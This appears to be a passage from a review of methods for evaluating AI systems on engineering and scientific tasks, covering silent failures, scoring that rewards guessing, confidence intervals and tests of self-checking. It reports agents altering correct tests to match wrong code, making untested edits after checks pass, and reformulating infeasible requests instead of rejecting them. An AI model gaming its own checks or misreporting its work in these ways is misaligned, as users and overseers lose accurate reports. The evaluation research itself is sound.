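
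Wu and colleagues report separately whether a run completed and whether it met its conditions. A completed run that meets all the conditions is a verified pass, and one that doesn't is a silent failure. With a structured specification and a fixed program to execute it, but no checks on the outcome, all five language models completed every one of 50 requests. Between 34% and 58% of those runs were silent failures. The full system, with monitoring and repair, gave these results:

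| Model | Completed | Verified pass | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 64% | 36% |

A fourth measure, prompt fidelity, compares the specification with the request. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on fidelity but had the fewest verified passes, so its scenarios mostly went wrong during the run, after it had specified the request correctly.

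Five of the 50 requests were infeasible and should have been rejected. Three of the models completed all 50, and each of the other two had one request rejected before the run. So at least four of the five infeasible requests ran to completion with every model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reformulate an infeasible request instead of rejecting it. Such a run ends either as a silent failure or as a verified pass on a request the user didn't make. Both outcomes raise the completion rate, while a correct rejection lowers it.

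### Who reads the result?

An open repair protects only users who read about it. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 marked 11 repaired problems as "solved". A program could catch six of these if it read the field for reasons as well as the status. The other five repairs appear only in the prose, where an engineer could find them.

The tester should therefore grade what the real user will read. If that user is a program that reads only the status and the numbers, a repair explained in prose counts as missed. If an engineer reads everything, the repair belongs in its own category rather than counting as a full success, because the system may have repaired the wrong thing, for example by ignoring an accurate gauge.

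If both kinds of user exist, the tester can publish two scores from the same replies. The tester should publish the exact answer format with any score based on the status field, because three of four models rejected far more flawed problems when the format offered "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for a defect type and a reason.

### What the errors cost

Suppose a suite has 20 solvable and 20 impossible cases, and two systems produce these results:

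| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable, correct | 19 | 15 |
| Solvable, rejected (false alarm) | 1 | 5 |
| Impossible, rejected | 12 | 19 |
| Impossible, missed | 8 | 1 |
| Right responses, of 40 | 31 | 34 |

B has the higher pooled score, but that score treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If a false alarm costs $f$ and a miss costs $m$, A's errors cost $f + 8m$ and B's cost $5f + m$. A is cheaper when

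$$f + 8m < 5f + m, \quad\text{or}\quad f > 1.75\,m.$$

So a false alarm would have to do more than 1.75 times as much harm as a miss. That is unlikely for a bridge, where a false alarm wastes an hour and a miss could bring the structure down. It could be true of a program that screens thousands of rough ideas for new alloys, if every candidate that passes is then tested in a laboratory. In that case a miss wastes one test, while a false alarm may rule out the best alloy.

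The comparison also depends on how common impossible requests are. They make up half of this suite but perhaps one in 20 of an engineering office's requests. At the same error rates, 2,000 office requests would give A 95 false alarms and 40 misses, and B 475 false alarms and 5 misses. B avoids 35 misses but adds 380 false alarms, so A is now the better choice unless a miss does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. Users can't do this calculation if a tester publishes only "34 of 40". They need the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately, and with 20 cases of each kind both rates are rough.

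If the 40 cases are 20 pairs of twins, the tester can also count the pairs in which a system handled both versions correctly. System A got at most 12 pairs right, because it rejected only 12 impossible cases. System B got at least 14, because it failed on six cases in all. Counting pairs exposes a system that doesn't distinguish solvable cases from impossible ones. A system that rejected everything would get 20 of the 40 cases right but no pairs, and so would a system that solved every solvable case and never rejected anything.

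### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Many benchmarks contain no impossible cases and give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to an exam in which a blank guarantees zero and a wild guess might be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten popular evaluations they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They argue that because developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, the scores help confident errors persist.

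Scoring by accuracy alone can penalize a safeguard that reduces wrong answers. With one simple safeguard, a model answers a factual question twice, compares its two answers and abstains if they disagree. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 4,326 questions from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked the safer version lower. But the published scores imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 28% to 9%. When each wrong answer was penalized by one point, the version with the safeguard scored higher, 0.52 to 0.43.

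The classic remedy is a penalty. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect $p - (1-p)L$ from giving it, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 1$ the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $L = 3$ when it is more than 75% sure.

This can be restated as weights on false alarms and misses. On a solvable case, a correct result loses nothing, a rejection loses $f$ and a wrong answer loses $m$, which is equivalent to a penalty of $L = m/f - 1$. The pooled score sets $m = f$, so $L = 0$ and any guess is at least as good as a rejection. Impossible cases change this, because rejecting them earns a point. Under the pooled score, a system then scores best by rejecting a case when the probability that the case is impossible exceeds the probability that the system's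 answer is right. Adding impossible cases to a suite therefore reduces the reward for guessing, but the reward is still too high for a user to whom misses do serious harm.

Kalai and colleagues also propose an open rubric, in which the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. With open rubrics, the two-answer safeguard raised the scores of all four models they tested at every penalty, including zero. Without the safeguard, all four answered too often even with the penalty stated, and at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

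Kalai and colleagues point out that real users seldom state such a penalty. In a boundary suite, an open rubric also hints that some of the problems should be rejected, much as a warning would, because it tells the system that it can earn credit by rejecting them. A tester can run the suite both with and without the rubric. The run without it shows what ordinary users will get, and the run with it shows whether the system can adjust when told the stakes.

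### The "hallucination rate"

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a related measure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the firm's test of factual knowledge, which originally had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

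$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

One possible score is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which also includes those it answered partially or not at all. At the start of November 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

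The most accurate model at that time was Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68% of answers right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. The same arithmetic on Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. The two models differ in the same way as systems A and B. Fable 5.1 scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.

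The rate can also change much more than accuracy does. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate on the earlier version of the test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly.

A model can have a low rate and still give many wrong answers, because the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and declined answers, which leaves out correct ones. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. Another that answers 50 correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 40%, although it gave twice as many wrong answers. The measure also doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered correctly, so a model that declines every question scores a perfect 0%.

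The rate needs care when applied to a boundary suite. Every question in the knowledge test has an answer, so whether a model should decline depends on what it knows, but in a boundary suite it depends on the problem itself, such as whether a beam is loaded past collapse. On the impossible half of a suite, the formula reduces to the miss rate if every run produces a reply, which gives 40% for system A and 5% for system B. On the solvable half, it mixes problems the system should have solved with problems it was wise to decline, so the false-alarm rate must be reported alongside it.

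### Repeated runs and human help

A system that handles a case correctly once may fail on the next run. Two measures summarise repeated runs in opposite ways. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If a system succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs, the usual estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

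Hamdi and colleagues give the example of three successes in five runs, with $k = 3$. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. Every choice includes at least one success because only two runs failed, so pass@3 is 100%. Only one choice has three successes, so pass^3 is 10%. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since a system with a true success rate of 60% would succeed three times in a row about 22% of the time.

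The gap is also wide in real results. On Hamdi and colleagues' simulation tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3 when it could run and revise its code. In Yang and Wang's tests, GPT-6-Sol solved 24 of the 25 harder problems in at least one of three runs, but only 16 in all three.

Pass@k is a fair measure when the user has a way to identify the successful run. A user who wants a Lean proof of a fixed statement can try three times and use the proof checker to find a valid proof. Someone with three different deflections for a column near buckling has no such checker, so pass^k is closer to what that person experiences. The same applies to impossible problems. Opus 5 rejected 29 of the 30 flawed twins in the best of its first three runs but only 23 in the worst, so an engineer who submitted each problem three times would have seen it miss at least seven at least once.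 For one of its tests, on data analysis, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives credit for a task only if all five runs succeed.

The tester has to define a run before counting runs. Hamdi and colleagues count everything an agent does before its final submission as one run, even if that includes ten rounds of debugging. This definition also suits a boundary suite, although the tester should score a result that needed a revised method as redesigned, not correct. If a product makes three internal attempts and rejects the request when they disagree, the three attempts count as one run because the user sees only the final outcome. But if the tester makes three attempts and keeps the best, the report should call this pass@3.

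Human help needs similar rules. The prepared reply to a clarifying question is part of the case, and every system that asks the question should get the same reply. Runs that receive any other help should be counted separately as assisted, along with how long the person spent. Otherwise a system could avoid every miss by handing each difficult case to an engineer. Handing over a solvable case that the system was supposed to handle alone is a false alarm.

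Even a neutral remark such as "please check that again" can help the system if the tester sends it only after wrong answers, because it reveals which answers are wrong. The tester should either send it after every answer or grade the first answer. Sending it every time also shows how often the system abandons a right answer when questioned.

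## How many cases are needed, and what does a failure rate mean?

Chengshuai Yang's headline rate of 1.5% comes from 2 silent failures in 134 cases. One more failure would have made it 2.2%, and one fewer 0.7%. With counts this small, the underlying rate could be several times higher or lower than the published figure, and a confidence interval shows by how much.

### Intervals for small counts

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains the failure rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For 2 failures in 134 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.3%. If the true rate were 5.3%, only 2.5% of 134-case suites would have two failures or fewer, and if it were 0.2%, only about 2.5% would have two or more. Yang also reports that 3 of 10 boundary inputs led to results that met the limit on average error but were physically wrong. The 95% interval for that rate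 is 7% to 65%.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that is usually a little narrower. If a suite of $n$ cases has an observed failure rate $\hat p$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The 95% Wilson interval is 0.4% to 5.3% for 2 failures in 134 cases, and 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) generally prefers it to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. The paper argues against the common textbook interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 2 failures in 134 cases, the textbook interval is −0.6% to 3.5%. After a suite with no failures, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the system could never fail. In the paper's simulations with 100 cases, it contained the true rate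 92.5% of the time instead of 95%.

Yang acknowledges that ten cases are too few and estimates that 100 to 200 are needed. If 60 of 200 cases failed, the rate would again be 30%, but the Wilson interval would be 24% to 37%.

A suite with no failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent cases all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Thirty clean cases are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to 1%. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided exact interval is about $3.7/n$.) The table shows how many cases a tester needs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below a target:

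| Target rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The tester has to choose the column before the run. Suppose the plan is 59 cases with no failures, but one fails, and the tester adds 34 more to reach the 93 in the next column, which allows one failure. A system with a true failure rate of 5% now has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

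### From chosen cases to real use

These formulas treat the cases as random draws from a larger population. Miller (2024) states this assumption explicitly in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagining an unseen "super-population" of questions. For a hand-written boundary suite, that population is the cases the same tester might have written in the same way, not the requests users send. A 30% failure rate on boundary cases therefore doesn't mean that 30% of users' results will fail. Yang's 1.5% has a similar problem, since no user's work would match its mix of cases.

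To estimate the rate in use, the tester weights each kind of case by its share of real requests. Suppose that 0.5% of requests lie near the boundary and fail 30% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time. The overall rate is

$$0.005 \times 30\% + 0.995 \times 1\% \approx 1.15\%.$$

The result depends on the assumed share:

| Requests near the boundary | Overall failure rate | Failures that come from near the boundary |
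|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 1.15% | 13% |
| 2% | 1.58% | 38% |
| 5% | 2.45% | 61% |
| 20% | 6.80% | 88% |

If boundary cases make up 5% of use instead of 0.5%, the overall failure rate roughly doubles. At 0.5%, a poor estimate of the boundary failure rate hardly matters. If the 30% boundary rate came from 3 failures in 10 cases, its interval of 7% to 65% puts the overall rate between 1.0% and 1.3%. But if the 1% ordinary rate came from 3 failures in 300 cases, its interval of 0.2% to 2.9% puts the overall rate between about 0.4% and 3.0%. A tester who wants to estimate the failure rate in use may therefore need more ordinary cases rather than more boundary cases.

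The tester can estimate the share of requests near the boundary from a random sample of logged requests. For columns, an engineer would calculate each buckling load and compare it with the requested load. If 5 of 1,000 sampled requests are near the boundary, the share is between about 0.2% and 1.2%, so the overall failure rate is between 1.05% and 1.34%. One project can produce hundreds of similar requests, so sampling projects first and then requests within them is safer. A new product has no logs, but the tester can use past jobs from the offices that will adopt it, or publish the overall rate for several possible shares, as in the table.

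Cases within the boundary region also need weights. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time on columns loaded to between 90% and 99% of buckling, 50% between 99% and 99.9%, and 90% between 99.9% and 100%. A suite with equal numbers of cases in each band has a failure rate of 50%. But if real loads are spread evenly from 90% to 100%, nine-tenths of them fall in the first band and one in a hundred in the last, so the failure rate for real requests in this region is about 14%.

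### Why thirty related cases count as fewer

Cases built to the same design tend to succeed or fail together. In Yang and Wang's first run, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 missed 12 of 90 flawed problems in total. They missed 8 of 18 on the beam with the contradictory gauge, but only 1 of 36 on the clamped strip and the shrink-fitted disk combined. If another gauge design had replaced the strip, the miss rate might have been much higher.

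If each design supplies $m$ cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a design, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For thirty problems from five designs, $m$ is 6. The effective number is 30 if $\rho = 0$, about 9 if $\rho = 0.5$, and 5 if the problems in each design always succeed or fail together. All the loads on one column's ladder form a cluster in the same way.

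The effect can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times larger, so the questions carried as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction still produced intervals that were too narrow when suites were small, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every size. With five designs, the tester should publish the result for each design so that readers can see whether one dominates the total.

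Repeated runs of one case also form a cluster, so ten runs each of 30 cases don't count as 300 independent cases. Miller gives an example where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the cases. Running every case twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. In this example, 300 cases run once give an average at least as precise as 100 cases run any number of times. Extra runs are still worthwhile when each new case needs an expensive reference solution, and they are needed to estimate pass^k.

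If only the listed cases matter, such as 20 load cases a client specified, there is no wider population to sample. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the only noise is then the variation between runs.

Grading with an AI model adds error that more cases won't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out variation from the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt. A tester can measure this variation by regrading a sample with another model and a reworded prompt.

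### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Two systems being compared should attempt the same cases, so that differences in difficulty affect both equally. McNemar's test uses only the cases that one system handled correctly and the other did not. If the systems are equally good, each of these cases is equally likely to favour either one.

Suppose system C handles 30 of 40 cases correctly and system D handles 22. These totals could arise in at least two ways:

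| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 21 | 13 |
| Only C right | 9 | 17 |
| Only D right | 1 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 1 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven | 2% | 17% |

Ten coin tosses seldom split 9 to 1, but 26 tosses fairly often split 17 to 9. The first possibility is therefore good evidence that C is better, and the second is only weak evidence, although the totals are the same. A published suite should include the result for every case so that others can make this comparison.

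Comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs makes smaller differences detectable. For typical models on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable gap is about 11 percentage points when the two models' averages are compared separately, 8 when their results are paired by problem, and between 2 and 4 when the paired results are also averaged over repeated runs.

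A very low P value, the chance in the table's last row, applies only to the runs it came from. On 21 of Yang and Wang's pairs, Opus 5 rejected 15 flawed problems that Opus 4.8 missed, while Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 missed. Equally good models would produce a split that uneven about once in 2,000 tries. But Opus 5 rejected fewer problems on the retest, and the split shrank to 2–0. The provider's model identifier was the same in both collections, so a model's behaviour can change even if its name doesn't. A tester comparing two hosted models should run them in the same period, alternating between them case by case, and repeat the comparison on another day.

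*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect such changes. Its null test compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't report a difference where none exists. The method also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. Showing that a difference is that small takes many cases. If a model gives the same outcomes on 30 cases in two collections, outcomes could still have changed on up to 10% of similar cases by the $3/n$ rule, so the tester can't conclude that the model's failure rate has moved by less than 5 points.

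### Many comparisons and a fixed plan

Fourteen models make 91 possible pairs. If all the models were equally good, a 5% threshold would produce up to four or five false differences on average. Holm's method corrects for this. With six comparisons, it multiplies the smallest P value by 6, the next by 5 and so on, and no adjusted value can be lower than the one before it. Yang and Wang named six comparisons in advance, and the one between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 had the second-smallest P value, so 0.0005 became 0.0026. If it had been the smallest of 91, it would have become 0.047, just below the 5% threshold.

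A shorter list of comparisons helps only if the tester writes it before seeing the results. Yang and Wang wrote their plan after scoring the first nine pairs and before creating the other 21, and they used only those 21 for their main tests. A plan for a boundary suite should also fix the number of cases and runs, how to treat timeouts, and the definition of "near the boundary". Otherwise the tester could change that definition from 5% to 2% below buckling after seeing which gives the better score.

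### Placing cases by difficulty

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each case is from the results of many systems. It starts with what the Stanford AIMS Lab calls a response matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each case. A common version gives the chance of success as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the case's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 88% if $a = 2$ but only 62% if $a = 0.5$. A case with high discrimination therefore separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty. A case that weak models pass and strong ones fail may have a wrong reference answer.

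The method needs results from many different models, and Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that rerunning one model doesn't create a new one. In their simulations with 100 or more models, quadrupling the number of models halved the error in the estimated difficulty. Fourteen models would give only rough estimates, and related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models to estimate the difficulty of questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Two random halves of the group gave almost identical difficulties (correlation 0.99), but the models came from only 50 combinations of model family and size, so different questions might be hard for a new kind of model.

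Some questions don't fit the scale. In Takayama and Shimizu's own analysis of MMLU, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions had zero discrimination. Calculating a question's difficulty involves dividing by its discrimination, so the difficulty becomes unstable as discrimination approaches zero.

The most informative cases also depend on the models under test. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the most informative half of a set of school arithmetic problems, once for fairly weak models and once for fairly strong ones. The two halves shared about 38% of their problems, fewer than two random halves would. A suite trimmed to suit today's models may therefore measure stronger ones poorly.

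A single ability score can also hide important differences between models. In the formula, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every case. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compare two models whose totals differed by 7 correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction. Some models also did better on questions with a particular answer, such as "yes". Removing this tendency from the scores of two models with nearly equal totals moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. A tendency to reject hard problems could distort scores on a boundary suite in the same way, so solvable and impossible cases need separate scales.

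The theory also assumes that a model's results on different cases are independent once its ability is known, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains. Cases from the same design are likely to break this assumption.

Finally, the method can't give the difficulty of a case that no model has attempted, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes. A tester can calculate a case's distance from a critical value before any model runs, and can use that distance to study a single system. Suppose a system solves 90% of columns loaded to 10% below buckling, 50% at 1% below and 10% at 0.1% below. With 20 different columns at each distance, the interval around the 50% is 30% to 70%, so the tester would know only roughly the distance at which the system fails half the time.

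## How is an AI system's own checking tested?

Many AI systems release whatever passes their own checks, so any error the checking stage lets through becomes a silent failure. In one set-up that Hamdi and colleagues tested, for example, a model could submit its code as soon as its latest run had ended without an error. Results for the whole system don't show how good such checks are. If a model writes correct code 95% of the time, a checking stage that approves everything will seem to work well until users bring harder tasks and the model makes more errors.

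A correct final answer can also hide failures in earlier steps. *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that calculate the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. In one task, the agents had to find how much more strongly a carbon monoxide molecule binds at one site on a platinum surface than at another. With the checking stage switched off, their answer was within 0.2% of an expert's, but only 81% of the essential steps had succeeded. The agents had chosen the thickness of the platinum slab and the amount of empty space above it without a converged test of either, and the resulting errors partly cancelled.

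### Planting one defect at a time

A tester can test a checking stage directly by planting one realistic defect in a copy of a sound piece of work. The checking stage then reviews the original and the copy separately. Its detection rate is the share of flawed copies it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound originals it rejects. The pair is like the consistent and flawed twins, except that the flaw is in the finished work instead of the problem.

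Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation testing, to judge a set of tests. A tool makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and the engineer counts how many changed versions fail at least one test. AI-written technical work often goes wrong in larger ways, such as a misread request, so the planted defects should include mistakes that AI systems have made.

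In the diffusion problem, the middle of the plastic sheet should be at 60.7 °C after ten minutes. Suppose the checking stage has three rules: every temperature stays between 0 and 100 °C, the two halves of the sheet match, and the middle never warms up.

| Planted defect | Calculated temperature | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 °C | Passes |
| Heat flows from cold to hot | Above 100 °C near the faces | Caught by the temperature limits |
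| One face insulated instead of kept at 0 °C | 80.3 °C | Caught because the halves differ |
| Heat capacity entered as 1 instead of 2 MJ/(m³·K) | 29.0 °C | Passes |

The rules catch two of the three defects, but they might have caught none if the tester had planted only wrong material values. The tester should therefore publish the result for each type of defect.

Some defects also have no effect on the result. After three hours the sheet is at 0 °C with either heat capacity, so missing the error shouldn't count against a checker that sees only the temperature. A checker that reads the input file should still catch it. Mutation testing has a related problem with "equivalent mutants", changes to the code that never alter what it does.

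### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi and colleagues measured how well 15 models write tests for 17 finite element tasks, which simulate structures by dividing them into small pieces. Each model tried every task five times, without running any code. It received the specification of the program and a description of each test to write, but neither the correct program nor the faulty ones. As in the original benchmark, a test had to accept the correct program and reject the faulty ones. In a separate trial, the same models wrote the programs themselves. Seven of the 15 show the range:

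| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.7% | 52.9% |

Fable 5.1 ranked first at writing programs but eighth at writing tests. Most of its gap with GPT-6 Astra in writing tests comes from problems about how thin plates bend and how joints weaken as they are pulled apart. On the six tasks of these two kinds, an average of 8% of Fable's tests succeeded, compared with 80% of Astra's. On the other 11 tasks, the averages were 73% for Fable and 84% for Astra. On two of the three plate tasks, all of Fable's programs were correct but none of its tests succeeded.

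The reverse also happened on a task that asks for the shape functions of the Specht element, which are formulas that describe how a small triangular piece of plate bends. GPT-6 Astra never wrote them correctly in this trial, but all its tests for them succeeded.

The combined score doesn't separate false alarms from missed faults. A test that rejects every program and a test that accepts every program both score zero.

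### How wrong code passes its author's tests

The agents behind the 249 wrong programs that Hamdi and colleagues studied had all done some checking. The weaknesses in it fall into six types, and many runs had more than one:

| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | The agent tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
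| Agent relied on general properties | 70.3% | The agent treated the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that the formulas were right |
| Test and code shared an error | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter in both |
| Agent changed the test to fit the code | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | An untested edit produced a negative value for accumulated strain |
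| Test was too lenient | 4.4% | The tolerance was larger than the expected displacement |

These percentages don't show how much harm each weakness causes, because they cover only failed runs. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as narrowly. The classification is also uncertain. Three AI judges fully agreed on 104 of the runs, and a fourth model decided the other 145.

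The list is still a useful source of defects to plant. To find out whether an agent changes its tests to fit its code, a tester can give it a faulty program with a correct test that fails, and see which of the two it changes. To test the release step, the tester can alter one line after the checks have passed. Of the 15 runs with untested edits, 14 came from the set-up that checked only that the latest run had ended without an error, and not that the submitted code was the code that had run.

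### A separate tester

Because of these failures, Hamdi and colleagues also tried giving the two jobs to different models. A coder wrote the program, and a tester could run it but not read its source. The tester wrote its own tests from the specification, kept them from one version to the next and sent comments to the coder. Only the tester could submit the program.

When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Fable 5.1 tested it, 79 of 85 runs (93%) ended in a correct program. When they switched roles, 75 runs (88%) did. Astra had succeeded 82% of the time and Fable 87% when each worked alone without running any code. Neither was tested alone with the ability to run and revise its code, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the roles. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 79% to 86% when it worked alone and could run and revise its code.

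One run shows how a separate tester can help. Fable's first program for a rubber-like material matched an exact solution for uniform stretching to about $10^{-11}$. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed 7 of the 15 tests. Fable corrected one error, which left four failures. Astra next moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point by that amount too, but the program got this wrong. The failure led Fable to a second error, in a derivative. The final version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation. Checking a general property can therefore be very good at exposing an error, even though passing such a check proves little.

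The testers also approved 16 wrong programs, 15 of which came from the Specht shape functions and the plate task in which the coder has to write those functions itself. On the shape functions, the testers approved wrong code in 8 of 10 runs. Yet all the tests that Fable and Astra wrote for the same functions in the earlier trial had succeeded, so a perfect score on planted faults did not predict how the testers would do in use. The planted faults may have been easier to catch than the mistakes models really make, or the models may have needed the earlier prompt to tell them what to test.

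### What fixed rules catch

A fixed rule applies the same test every time and takes few resources to run, but it checks only for what its author thought of. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, planted defects in two ways to test the rules of a system that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. First, they fed wrong values directly to the rules that review finished simulations. The rules caught all 15 wrong values and flagged none of the correct ones.

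Then they planted seven defects, one at a time, in a real input file and switched off the checks that normally come before the simulation. Four defects stopped the simulator and the rules caught another, but two went undetected. One of these was a negative rock density, which an earlier check would have rejected in normal operation. The density rule had worked in the first test, but in a real run it reads the density of the fluid instead. Testing a rule on its own therefore isn't enough, and the tester also has to send defects through the files the system uses.

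The other defect set the permeability of the sealing layer above the store to that of the storage rock, so the layer no longer sealed. The value is normal for rock, and the output matched that of the correct file over the simulated period, so only comparing each layer with the request would reveal the error. One of the system's checks does compare permeabilities with the request, but it passes if any value in the file, from any layer, is within a factor of 12 of the requested one.

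Checks based on conservation laws miss the same kind of error. During development, one request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for four years and then monitor the site until the end of the tenth year. The AI-written files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and didn't stop the injection on time. At 10 kg per second for all ten years, the total would be 12.5 times the requested amount. These runs passed the mass-balance rule because the stored gas equalled the injected gas. Taverniers and colleagues then added checks that compare the rate and dates with the request.

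Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *AutoMOOSE*, describe a system with a final stage, called the Skeptic, that tries to prove each finished simulation wrong. Its main subject is grain growth, in which the small crystals in a metal merge and their number $N$ falls. The Skeptic checks that the run finished, that it started with the requested number of grains and that the number never rose. It also checks the law

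$$\frac{1}{N(t)} - \frac{1}{N_0} = kt,$$

where $N_0$ is the initial number and $k$ is a positive rate. The results must lie close to a straight line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90 (1 is a perfect fit).

On 25 tasks, 15 simulations met all the benchmark's criteria, and the Skeptic passed exactly those 15. This agreement is weak evidence that the Skeptic works, because the benchmark, like the Skeptic, required a finished run and the same $R^2$. The comparison included no sound simulation with a planted defect.

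The straight-line rule checks the form of the law but not the rate. In a separate example with 15 grains, copper coarsened about 20 times as fast at 750 K as at 450 K, and the 750 K run had an $R^2$ of 0.95. If a user asked for 450 K and the system simulated 750 K, the result would pass. The correct run at 450 K had a rate within 0.5% of that from a human-written simulation, but it would fail with an $R^2$ of 0.75 because only two grains had disappeared, too few to show a straight line. The Skeptic can attribute such a failure to the run being too short, so a tester should record the reason as well as the verdict.

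A real defect in the benchmark points the same way. In four tasks, the system used placeholder material values that made the grain boundaries far too mobile. According to the table of results, three of these simulations still met the straight-line criterion, and what stopped all four was that they didn't finish. (Elsewhere Manna and colleagues write that the solver failed at its first step, which would have left nothing to fit.)

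For alloys that separate into two phases, the Skeptic applies a stricter test, because the total amount of each metal must stay constant. In a simulation of one such alloy, iron-chromium, the amount of chromium changed by 6 parts in a million, within the limit of 10.

### What AI judges add

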